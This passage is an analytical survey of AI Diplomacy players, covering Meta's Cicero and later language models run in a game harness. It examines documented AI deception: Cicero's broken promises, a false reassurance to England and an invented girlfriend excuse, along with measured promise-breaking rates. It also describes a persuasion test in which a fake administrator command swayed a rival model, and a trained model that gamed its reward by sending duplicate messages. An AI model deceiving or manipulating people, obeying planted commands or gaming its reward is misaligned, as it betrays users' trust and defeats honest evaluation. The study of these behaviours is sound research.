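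CTRL-D's 95 per cent precision is based on only 20 messages. The researchers also didn't compare CTRL-D with the same network without Cicero's values, so it isn't clear how much of its precision comes from the values and how much from the wording of the messages. Its misses are easier to explain, since 41 of the 61 lies it failed to catch proposed no orders that the parser could extract.

### Cicero as an adviser

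In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues tested what Cicero knows about dealing with people by turning it into an adviser called Pholus. It followed a person's game and suggested the orders and messages Cicero would have chosen in their place, updating them whenever the person sent a message. Forty-one players, including veterans and people who had never played Diplomacy, took part in twelve games. On each turn, the program randomly assigned each player to receive advice on moves, messages, both or neither.

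| | Move advice accepted (%) | Message advice accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6 | 6.3 |
| Veterans | 6.4 | 3.4 |

Players gained the most supply centres on turns when they had both kinds of advice. Advice on messages alone went with slightly worse results. The effects were small. Having no advice reduced a player's gain by about 0.05 centres per turn, or 0.7 over fourteen turns if the reductions add up. Gu and colleagues found that advice brought novices up to the veterans' level. In the five games where novices received both kinds, only one player was eliminated before the end.

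The acceptance rates understate how useful the messages were, because players often rewrote a suggestion in their own words. When Pholus suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", for example, one player sent the same question as a full sentence. Players found the messages better for quick exchanges than for detailed plans. They also complained that the advice on moves could be short-sighted and fail to account for their alliances. A player who wanted an alliance with a neighbour might receive orders to attack that neighbour. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice suited the plans Cicero would have made for itself more than the player's own, as one would expect from a planner that cannot represent a commitment beyond the current turn.

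In one game, a player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn because Russia had more units nearby. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested evasive replies, including "I thought you were lying". The player ignored them, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and held the city.

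## Cicero's reported deceptions

One of the replies Pholus drafted for Italy, "I thought you were lying", resembles an excuse Cicero once gave a person it had attacked. In 2023, researchers outside Meta cited that excuse, a double-cross and a false claim to have a girlfriend, and called Cicero "an expert liar", though its developers had called it honest. Meta did not dispute the messages in its reply, so the disagreement is over what produced them and whether a program can deceive without meaning to.

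### What the developers claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues write that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, and that Cicero still reached human level because the planner controlled its messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The claim rests mainly on Cicero's design, in which its own half of the intent behind each message is the action it currently plans to play. They acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

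Mike Lewis, one of the paper's corresponding authors, made the stronger claim in 2022 that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". In the Reddit answer about Cicero changing its mind, MetaAI_Official also said that the best players lie very infrequently because lying destroys the trust they have built.

On this account, honesty is a way for Cicero to win. Its expected scores don't reward telling the truth, so its honesty depends entirely on the choice of intents and the filters. The public claim that Cicero is "largely honest" allows for some lies, so it is weaker than the claim that Cicero will "never intentionally backstab", which allows for none unless a broken promise can be unintentional.

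### The cases against Cicero

In their survey *AI Deception* (2023; published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues compared these claims with transcripts of Cicero's games. They say an honest commitment requires a player to mean a promise when making it and then to keep it. They found examples of Cicero failing to do each.

The main example that Park and colleagues give comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany decided to invade the North Sea. Cicero then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. When England seemed to believe this, Cicero told Germany that the attack could begin. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception.

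Their examples of betrayal are simpler. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep units out of a zone between them, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia and then attacked. When the player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria.

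The last example is about Cicero's absence from a game rather than its orders. Cicero's computers failed for ten minutes, and when Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been. It replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues took the example from Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, who published it in 2022.

These examples show that Cicero sent false messages and broke agreements. They don't show how often, because Park and colleagues looked for deceptions and chose the clearest, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games in which an automatic detector found broken commitments in a smaller share of Cicero's messages than of people's. Park and colleagues also write that repeated deception helped Cicero win game 438141 with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Deception may have helped,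 but a strong player can win a single game by that margin for other reasons.

They mistakenly write that the developers trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the human games. Bakhtin and colleagues trained only the intent model on that subset, and did not run it during play. The language model that wrote Cicero's messages was also trained on data from players who lied.

### Meta's reply and other answers

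The Guardian reported the survey in May 2024 under the headline *Is AI lying to me?*. Park told the newspaper that Meta's "rosy language" had made him suspicious because backstabbing is one of the most important concepts in the game. A Meta spokesperson replied that Cicero was "purely a research project", that its models were trained solely to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products. This reply addresses the worry that such a program might deceive people outside the game, but not any of the examples or the claim of honesty.

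Cicero's developers, Bakhtin and colleagues, had discussed that worry in their 2022 supplement, writing that a conversational program might learn to nudge people towards some objective. They noted that Cicero's control over messages concerned only plans in a board game, but that the same technique might be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them. They called for more research before anyone used it elsewhere.

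Other researchers doubted the description of Cicero as a master of deception, a phrase that Park and colleagues repeated in The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May attributes Cicero's strength to its knowledge of good moves and says that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". Wongkamjan and colleagues list deception among the uses of language that a program would need to truly master the game, and conclude that Cicero has not mastered communication. *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the deceptions were flagrant, complains that Meta's paper reported none of them, and asks how they came about. Cicero's design explains much of how they arose.

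### The price of a broken promise

Cicero picks the action with the highest u + λ log τ, which is its expected score adjusted for its probability under the anchor policy, and a promise raises τ for the promised action. Cicero therefore breaks its word when

u(stab) − u(promised action) > λ · ln [τ(promised action) / τ(stab)]

The right-hand side is the gain in expected score above which Cicero breaks its promise. If λ is 0.003, the promised action has probability 0.5 and the stab has probability 0.01, this threshold is 0.003 × ln 50, or about 0.012. That is about a twelfth of the 0.143 an average player expects.

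Making the stab look less likely raises the price slowly, because the formula uses a logarithm:

| Anchor probability of the stab (promised action at 0.5) | Gain needed to break the promise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 |

If a game stopped with five survivors on 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres, the player with four could have raised its sum-of-squares score from 5.3 to 8.4 per cent by capturing one more from the player with six on the last turn. That gain of 0.031 is larger than any penalty in the table. League games ended after 1908, so in the last autumn Cicero would break almost any promise to gain a guaranteed supply centre, if the capture was among the 35 actions it considered.

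Promises may have affected Cicero's orders more on the first turn, when its λ values were ten times larger. If the multiplier also applied to the λ for its own orders, the penalty rose from 0.012 to about 0.12.

Cicero resembles the Conditional Deviators that Kramár and colleagues built, which broke a contract whenever they estimated any gain from doing so. Cicero requires the estimated gain to pass a threshold, but the threshold is low, and Cicero's expected scores don't account for what the particular player it betrays will write, remember or tell neighbouring players.

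#### How a sincere promise becomes a false one

Making a promise can also give Cicero a reason to break it. Suppose Cicero plays England in the example of Prussia and Berlin, and at first estimates a 0.3 chance that Germany will attack Prussia. Supporting the attack is then worth 0.146 to Cicero and sailing into Berlin is worth 0.144, so Cicero plans to support the attack and promises to do so.

Germany believes the promise and answers that it will attack. In the five-minute games, Cicero could reuse a plan for several outgoing messages, but it planned again after receiving a reply. It now estimates a 0.8 probability that Germany will attack, which would leave Berlin empty. Cicero values giving support at 0.156 and moving to Berlin at 0.184. The 0.028 gain from the stab is more than twice the 0.012 penalty, so Cicero orders the fleet to Berlin.

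The message was true when Cicero sent it, and the developers are right that Cicero later changed its plan. But the change was predictable, because the victim's trust made the betrayal advantageous. Cicero can do the same to any player who exposes a supply centre by relying on a promise, without ever sending a message that contradicts its current plan.

#### The broken agreements

This mechanism is enough to explain both betrayals. An agreement to keep units out of a zone, or not to attack Russia, is supposed to last several turns, but Cicero had only the imitation intent model's predictions for later turns. On the next turn the planner started again, and the agreement affected it only through the message text, which lowered the probability that the anchor policy gave to an attack. A modest gain from attacking would outweigh that effect.

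Soon after agreeing to the demilitarised zone, Cicero proposed to Germany an attack on England. The proposal may have come in the same turn or the next. If it was the same turn, a new message had probably changed the plan. In either case, Cicero could have made the agreement in good faith.

Cicero's explanation to Russia is poor evidence of why it attacked. The planner does forecast whether Russia will attack, and a forecast that it would do so would have made peace less valuable. But the language model that wrote the reply received only the conversation, the board, recent orders and an intent for the current and coming turns, not the forecasts behind the earlier attack. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the language model was commonly weak at explaining the reasons for a set of actions. It most likely produced the excuse because people often write such things after betraying another player,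 though the excuse might still be accurate by coincidence.

### The North Sea

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea messages, because Cicero offered to protect England only after it had planned the attack with Germany. For a person, this order of events would be close to proof, since someone who has just agreed to an attack normally still intends it when writing the next letter. Cicero does not store such an intention. Its agreement with Germany was text in a conversation, and its planner could choose something else a minute later. Still, a change of mind would require the planner to switch from attack to defence and back again in step with the messages, which is possible but unlikely.

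The timing of the attack offers a better explanation. If Cicero and Germany were discussing a later turn, the planner had not chosen the attack. For each message, the imitation intent model predicted the later orders from the board and the conversation with that one partner. It would likely predict a joint invasion when Cicero wrote to Germany and friendly moves when it wrote to England. Cicero could therefore discuss an invasion with one player and a defence with the other without any part of it comparing the two plans.

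If the attack was for the current turn, the planner was considering it while Cicero was reassuring England. In that case, the intent for England contained the French attack and the plausible English action that suited France best, presumably one that left the North Sea weakly defended. The language model had to write a message consistent with both. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the model had trouble with hostile intents, since people rarely state such plans honestly to the victim. The model's input also included as many of Cicero's messages to Germany as would fit, and its training games included many players who plotted with one neighbour while reassuring another.

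Cicero's filters were unlikely to stop such a message. One compares messages with Cicero's planned action, and in testing it missed about a third of contradictions. It might not have detected a contradiction here, because a promise to help if somebody else attacks implies little about Cicero's own orders for the turn.

The value filter would have favoured the reassurance, because an attack on the North Sea scores better if England feels safe. The filter drops the three of eight candidate messages that give Cicero's planned action the lowest value. If one candidate were a false reassurance and the other seven were vague or hinted at trouble, Cicero would send the reassurance one time in eight without the filter and one time in five with it. The filter cannot write a lie, and it applied only about 15 per cent of the time, but when it did, it could make Cicero more likely to send a useful lie.

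The filter would also have removed honest warnings, as intended. Cicero misleads the victim of a planned attack in large part by omitting information, and its developers designed it to omit that information.

Cicero's use of separate machines for its conversations is a weaker explanation. A message to England might not reflect what Germany had just written, but Cicero needed only 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message. That delay could explain a reassurance written while Germany was agreeing, but not one written minutes later.

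None of these mechanisms involves planning a false alliance, which is how Park and colleagues describe the episode. The planner could not represent an alliance or a later betrayal. But if the attack was for the current turn, the reassurance was not an accident either, because two steps in the design favoured messages that would leave England exposed.

### The phone call

The planner played no part in Cicero's false claim to have a girlfriend. An intent consists of orders, so nothing in Cicero planned what it would say about itself, and the language model answered the question as a person might have.

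The filters were badly suited to catching this reply. The sixteen nonsense classifiers were trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, and an ordinary excuse about a phone call looks like a real human message. The reply would barely change anyone's forecast of Cicero's orders, which gave the other two checks little basis for rejecting it. The developers also had a list of blocked words and phrases meant to catch such inventions, which caught ten of 1,330 unfiltered messages. The list could only cover inventions that someone had thought of, and it evidently did not cover a phone call with a girlfriend.

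Park and colleagues suggest that Cicero's lie about having a girlfriend may have helped it by making it seem human. It may have, but no part of Cicero chose the message for that reason. It was the experimenters who wanted the other players to believe that Cicero was human. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they did not tell players which games included the program because they wanted to see whether it could pass as a person and expected players who knew to treat it differently. They told everyone after the experiment ended and asked for consent before publishing conversations. The lie therefore supported a false belief that was already a condition of the experiment, though the experimenters had not asked Cicero to invent a private life.

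### What a record of Cicero's plans would show

The intent behind a message could show whether Cicero was sincere in a statement about the current turn. Transcripts of messages and orders do not include this intent, and the final orders are a poor substitute because Cicero may have planned again after sending the message. Park and colleagues cite no intents for their examples, and Meta cited none in its reply defending Cicero. The Cicero team released code and supplementary data with its paper. If those files include the intent for each message, anyone can check the North Sea case directly.

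If they do not, someone with the code and the trained networks could run an approximate test. They could restore the board and the conversations as they stood when Cicero wrote to England, run the planner a hundred times and count how often it chose the attack. The test needs many runs because the planner samples its candidate actions and its forecasts at random. If the planner chose the attack in nearly every run, Cicero almost certainly had it planned when it reassured England, but if it did so in half of them, the test would be inconclusive.

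The test also needs every message Cicero had received, because its plan depends on its conversations with all six other players. If some players withheld consent, their messages may be missing from the public record. Where Cicero wrote about a later turn, even a complete log would contain only the imitation intent model's guesses at future orders. One could check whether the guesses for Germany and England conflicted, but there would be no plan to compare them with.

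### Whether to call it deception

In ordinary usage, a deceiver knows that a statement is false and wants the listener to believe it. MetaAI_Official used that meaning when it wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie". Park and colleagues instead define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. They leave out intention because it is hard to say whether an AI system has beliefs and desires. They argue that the important question for reducing risk is whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

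Research on human players has used the sender's intention to identify lies. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected about 17,000 messages from Diplomacy games in which senders marked whether each message was truthful as they wrote it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. About one message in twenty was a lie. The senders' labels distinguish lies from later changes of plan, which only the sender can tell apart at the time. The recipients' labels distinguish lies from successful deceptions, which must go undetected, as Wongkamjan and colleagues also write.

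Nobody can ask Cicero to mark its messages, but its intent is roughly equivalent to the sender's mark. By that standard, Cicero lied when a message contradicted its current plan. In the designers' test on messages from an early version, the check for contradictions let through about 760 messages, of which 7 were false, a little under 1 per cent. At the same rate, Cicero would have sent about 50 false messages in the league, or slightly more than one per game. This estimate rests on only seven messages and excludes false statements about other players, later turns and having a girlfriend. With those limits, it supports "largely honest", but it supports "never" only if these messages are treated as errors of the language model, which is a reasonable way to describe most of them.

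Park and colleagues' definition gives a different result, and its main difficulty is the word "systematic". The requirement that deception pursue something other than truth excludes almost nothing in a game, since any program that plays to win does that. "Systematic" requires a pattern, which a handful of chosen examples cannot establish. Cicero's design is more convincing evidence of one, because a planner that makes sincere promises and drops them once the victim relies on them will regularly produce false beliefs and profit from them. A person who did this repeatedly could not keep explaining it as a change of mind.

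Cicero's value filter selects messages by their effect on the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they built it so that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". If Cicero plans to attack England, for example, it estimates what England will do while unaware of the attack, and discards messages that would lead England to act in ways that are worse for Cicero. This comes closer to intending a false belief than the developers' statements suggest, although the filter only removes the worst candidate messages and does not search for false ones.

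The rules of Diplomacy permit lying, so saying that Cicero deceived people does not in itself criticize how it played. Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, told the Guardian that deceit can sometimes be desirable in an AI system. Park and colleagues are concerned with what such programs might do outside the game and what the case implies about training. They conclude that systems can "unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when people try to make them honest.

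Cicero fits the paper's conclusion less well than its other examples from games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, learned to feint, and Pluribus, a poker program, learned to bluff, because those tactics won games. Cicero's self-play contained no messages, so it never rewarded or penalized false statements. Cicero's readiness to break a promise follows from a formula its designers wrote and a number they chose, 0.003. Its false statements came from imitating human players, so a model that only imitated the same players, with no planner and no reward for winning, would also have told England that the North Sea was safe.

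## General-purpose language models as Diplomacy players, 2023 to 2026

In Cicero, one network wrote the messages and a planner chose the orders. From 2023, researchers also tried general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without a planner built for Diplomacy. In these systems, a single model reads a description of the game and writes the messages, the orders and any notes about the other players.

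An early example, *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi and colleagues, 2023), changed the rules so that players also earned points for keeping fewer units than their supply centres allowed. Its language models reached peaceful outcomes, but an aggressive player could easily exploit them. Richelieu (Guan and colleagues, 2024) returned to the goal of conquest. It instructed its model to reason about the other players, set subgoals and reflect on earlier play, and it also used a form of self-play.

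Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets almost any language model play full-press Diplomacy without further training. The harness is software that turns the game into text for the model and the model's replies into orders.

### What the model is given

The harness describes the board in words. For each of the player's units it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest units of other powers and the nearest supply centres the player does not own, with the shortest path to each. The model also gets the recent orders, its own goals, its private notes and a rating for each rival (enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally).

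On each turn, all seven players usually write three rounds of simultaneous messages, each addressed to one rival or to everyone. Between rounds, each model is prompted to summarise the talks, state its intent for the turn and update its goals and ratings. It is then prompted for some reasoning, followed by its orders.

The model's picture of another player therefore consists of a rating, some notes and whatever it works out afresh from the text. Suppose it plays Germany, and England has promised to support the attack on Prussia. The notes can record the promise and the rating can be "friendly". But Germany should attack only if the support is more than 50 per cent likely, and a "friendly" rating does not give the probability that a particular fleet will support the attack. Duffy and colleagues do not ask for a forecast of other players' orders in any of the prompts they print. If the model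 makes one, it does so in its reasoning or without putting it into words.

The ratings show how far two players agree about their relationship. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek gave a rival the same rating that the rival gave them 60 to 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4o gave the lower rating in more than 40 per cent of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick gave the higher one in 40 per cent. Agreement is a weak test of insight, because two players who both answer "neutral" out of caution also agree.

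### Scores

Duffy and colleagues compared models by having each play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ended by 1925. France scored one point for each year it survived, each supply centre it held and each year by which it won early. The results are consistent with counting years from 1900, so a France that survived to 1925 with its three original centres would score 28, and one that won in 1915 with 18 centres would score 53.

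OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. Mistral-Small scored 31.1, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, scored 29.4, so it hardly grew. The leaders' scores have margins of error of about three points each, so their order is uncertain. Scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' general ability as people rate it on the website Chatbot Arena. Between 6 and 14 per cent of orders were invalid. None of the games included people, so the scores can't be compared with Cicero's. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

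Players usually rate a power lower as its army grows. Of the two leaders, o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when its army was large, while Kimi-K2 did not. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations made o3 reluctant to attack its friends. When they repeated the test without messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1, which probably is not. This fits their explanation, but also the simpler one that Kimi-K2 gained more than o3 from messaging.

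### Changing a rival's rating

Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily messages change the rating one model gives another. They started from a position in 1920 in which all six rivals rated Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over using a given method. They replayed that round of talks 20 times for each method. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini took turns as Turkey, and Mistral-Small played the six rivals. Any rating better than "enemy" counted as a success.

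Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. In the version published a year later, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) add that the confidence intervals for those three appeals include zero. Even lies succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. A fake administrator's command, which ordered the recipient to obey Turkey and answer "Yes, my liege", was the most effective method and succeeded 31 per cent of the time. It also moved the ratings more than twice as far as the best ordinary method.

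Russia's false thanks had a similar effect on Cicero's imitation model, but the harness has no planner to check the result. The experiment recorded ratings, not orders, so it doesn't show that a rival who had just sworn obedience would have stopped attacking Turkey. It also tested only one target model, a small one.

### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues measured how often models keep their word by having one copy of GPT-4o find promises in the messages and another judge whether the next orders kept them. The analysis covered eight games for each of four models. The table gives the percentage of promises broken.

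| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Across all promises, the rate ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the models were beginning to consider strategic disadvantages, since they kept the promises that limited them least.

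Many of the broken promises in the last column may instead be mistakes. A player can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, and these models often did nothing. With the basic prompts, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 per cent of the time. Keeping a promise of support requires an order that exactly matches another player's move. The harness lists the supports a player can give its own units but leaves the model to work out those it can give other players' units, and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

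The first column is better evidence of betrayal, because breaking a non-aggression pact usually takes a deliberate attack. Kimi-K2 broke about half of the promises in that column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke fewer than a fifth. Kimi-K2 also promised joint attacks more often, but this explains little of its higher overall rate of broken promises, because it would still have broken about 48 per cent with Gemini's mix of promises.

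The judging is also subject to error. On 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges agreed 84 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The judges differed only in their randomness settings, so the check shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent but not that its judgments are correct.

### Private notes as evidence of intention

It was not possible to tell reliably from the transcripts cited against Cicero whether a player had lied or changed its mind. The harness, by contrast, keeps a written record of each model's stated intentions, because its summary prompt instructs the model to list the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them".

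Suppose a model playing England notes after the first round of talks that it will take Berlin and should keep Germany confident. In the second round it promises Germany support, and then it orders a fleet to Berlin. The note contradicts the promise and came before it, so a later change of mind can't explain the promise.

In the most detailed case in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened in autumn 1906 to invade Italy unless Italy pulled back two armies. In return it offered to send a French army to Tuscany and to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, did everything France asked. In spring 1908 France invaded, writing in its diary that the army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy and could move on to Rome. The entry shows that the attack was planned when France ordered it, but not what France intended three turns earlier,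 when it made the offer.

Even a well-timed note may not show what the model intends. The model writes it because a prompt asks for it, and a prompt that asks whether the model will keep its word also suggests breaking it. Its training data include a great deal of fiction and history in which schemers keep diaries, so it can write a schemer's note without planning a betrayal, much as Cicero made up an excuse about a phone call. A model may also attack after writing notes that mention no such plan.

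The harness feeds the notes back into the prompt for orders, so they can influence the model's moves. Anyone can test how much they matter by restoring a position, changing "will take Berlin" to "will support Germany" and replaying the turn a hundred times. If the fleet's orders follow the edited note, the note works as a plan. Duffy and colleagues built the tool for such replays and used it to study persuasion and prompts.

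In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia took the city and went on to Ankara. In its last exchange, Turkey agreed to disband its remaining fleet and passed on intelligence about Italy. Duffy and colleagues contrast this with the bullying of Italy and infer some form of opponent assessment, though they call the mechanism unclear. The two games also differ in country, position and who was winning, and the printed prompts don't identify the model a player faces. Swapping o3 and Devstral-Small in the same position would show whether the opponent made the difference.

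### The 2025 exhibition

The harness grew out of a public exhibition that the media company Every launched in June 2025. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, 18 models took part, seven to a game, and each could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. Alex Duffy's accompanying article says the models that did best "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". DeepSeek-R1 wrote, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Other AI Models Play a Strategy Game* reports that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns and told different players incompatible stories. The launch notice, Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, says Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing.

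These are the organisers' impressions and press accounts of games the organisers found striking, so they show that such play happened but not how often. "Learned" is the wrong word, since the models did not train between games. The later measurements offer some support for the description of Claude. Claude Opus 4 was the only model that did not increasingly rate its rivals as enemies as it gained supply centres.

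Similar conduct occurs outside Diplomacy. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game whose prompt gives little beyond the rules, 28 per cent of the messages from players losing the endgame contained threats that the players could not carry out.

### Fine-tuning a language model to play without messages

The models in the harness are weak at choosing orders. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) addressed this weakness in *DipLLM* by fine-tuning a language model, that is, continuing its training on a small, specialised set of examples. Their program plays only no-press Diplomacy.

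DipLLM chooses its orders one unit at a time, as DipNet does. The target for the whole action comes from piKL. To turn it into targets for single units, Xu and colleagues rate each order by the total weight of the actions that could still follow from it.

Suppose England has a fleet and an army, and piKL gives these weights to four actions:

| | Army holds | Army moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet supports Germany | 3 | 1 |
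| Fleet sails to Berlin | 2 | 1 |

The fleet's support has a total weight of 4 out of 7, so the model should choose it with probability 4/7. The army should then hold with probability 3/4. The product is 3/7, the pair's share in the table. Xu and colleagues prove that this works for any number of units.

DipLLM's training examples came from games played by DipNet, the 2019 imitation network. piKL then calculated expected scores for the actions, with DipNet as the anchor policy. DipLLM does not run the piKL search itself but, like DipNet, goes directly from the position to its orders, so any forecast of the other six players is implicit in its training examples.

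In games among a pool of five programs, DipLLM scored 23.0 per cent, while a version of Cicero without messages or search, which chose orders directly from its network, scored 20.8 per cent. Playing alone against six copies of Cicero that did search, DipLLM still won more than an equal share of games. These results give some evidence of DipLLM's tactical skill but don't measure how well it reads people, which Cicero's planner needed conversations to do.

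Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5 per cent of Cicero's training data, but they estimated the amount of data Cicero used from its computing power. The comparison also makes DipLLM seem more data-efficient than it was, because its training examples depended on DipNet, which had already learned from human games.

In their tests against six DipNets, a language model without fine-tuning scored 0.2 per cent when it wrote all its orders at once and 9.9 per cent when it chose them unit by unit. Fine-tuning raised the unit-by-unit score to 29.4 per cent. General training on text had therefore supplied some ability to play, but not enough to reach an average player's score of 14.3 per cent.

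### How people and models negotiate

Li and colleagues compared the way people and language models write to each other, using the eight tactics mentioned earlier in connection with Cicero's messages. Their list follows Aristotle's division of rhetoric:

- Appeals to credibility: discussing moves, and sharing information about other players.
- Appeals to logic: giving reasons.
- Appeals to emotion: building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and offering personal thoughts.

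Three members of Li's team labelled the tactics in 128 messages by hand, then tested how well language models could reproduce the labels. The models agreed with these labels better than paid online workers had, and Qwen3-8B did best when its prompt included both definitions and examples. The team then used Qwen3-8B to label about 4,000 games. Discussing moves was most closely associated with gaining supply centres, followed by building rapport. Sharing personal thoughts had the weakest association. Winners also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centres, so a strong position doesn't explain the whole difference. But a program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right only about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

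Li and colleagues suggest that talk about moves works because it is hard to fake, since a detailed proposal takes effort and reveals information. A language model can write one with no effort, and the models in the harness often failed to deliver the support they promised, so their detailed offers are much less reliable.

To compare models with people, Li and colleagues had three models each write a reply at 1,000 points in human games. A version of Llama trained to imitate a reasoning model was the least like people, and it differed most in discussing moves and sharing information. All three models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centres brought every model closer to people. Li and colleagues did not test whether the tuned models would win more games, and a model can learn to write like a player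 without getting better at predicting what that player will do.

### Human text, prompts and play

Cicero's parts could be traced separately to human data, self-play and its designers' choices. This is harder with general-purpose models because a single network does everything and developers seldom publish the training data. The models have plainly learned from human text how allies, bullies and traitors write. Duffy and colleagues suspect that the training data contained much less about Diplomacy strategy, which would explain why the models so often left their units in place.

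Prompts changed that behaviour greatly. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive versions, the last of which described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell by more than half, to 24.1 per cent, and Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France instead of three. Even the basic version instructed every player to expand aggressively, and the prompt for orders includes the words "nothing else will do" about 18 supply centres. Some of the betrayals in these games may therefore be the result of models following their instructions. The published comparisons of prompts cover holds, successful orders and wins, so they don't show whether a milder prompt would have led to fewer broken promises. Prompts can't be the whole explanation, because o3 and Claude Opus 4 behaved very differently in the same exhibition. One likely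 reason for that difference is the further training their developers gave them after the initial training on general text.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by having it play full-press games in the same harness. The model played 16 games from each starting point, and training made the choices from games that scored above the group's average more likely. It earned one point for each supply centre gained and lost one for each centre lost, with smaller rewards for holding more centres than it began with and for each message sent while negotiating. Each run had 3,200 games, which stopped after ten phases.

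Only one of the two runs improved. Yan and colleagues traced the difference to whether the model had learned to use the command that ends a phase, which has nothing to do with other players. Some changes in the successful run did involve other players. The features that best distinguished early games from late ones included questions meant to gather intelligence and proposals to divide the map into spheres of influence, along with a growing habit of writing like Napoleon. The researchers also considered whether the model's habit of offering pacts to powers it was secretly planning to attack had changed. Knowing about this habit did not significantly help other language models distinguish early samples from late ones, so the experiment gives no good evidence that play taught deception.

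Training also taught the model to exploit the scoring. Each message was worth 0.02 points, so 50 messages scored as much as one supply centre, and the model began to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, although these scored nothing. A trained model's private notes can therefore reflect habits learned from the scoring of other behaviour, as well as its plans.

Yan and colleagues then instructed an untrained model to follow ten of the behaviours they had found. Its average score as France rose from 38.2 to 43.7, over ten games with the instructions and ten without. If the printed margins are standard deviations, the gain is only about two standard errors, which is weaker evidence than the significance they report. The result still suggests that part of what the trained model learned in 3,200 games could be written in a prompt. It is unknown whether training also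 made the model better at predicting its rivals, because nobody asked it to predict their orders before or after training.
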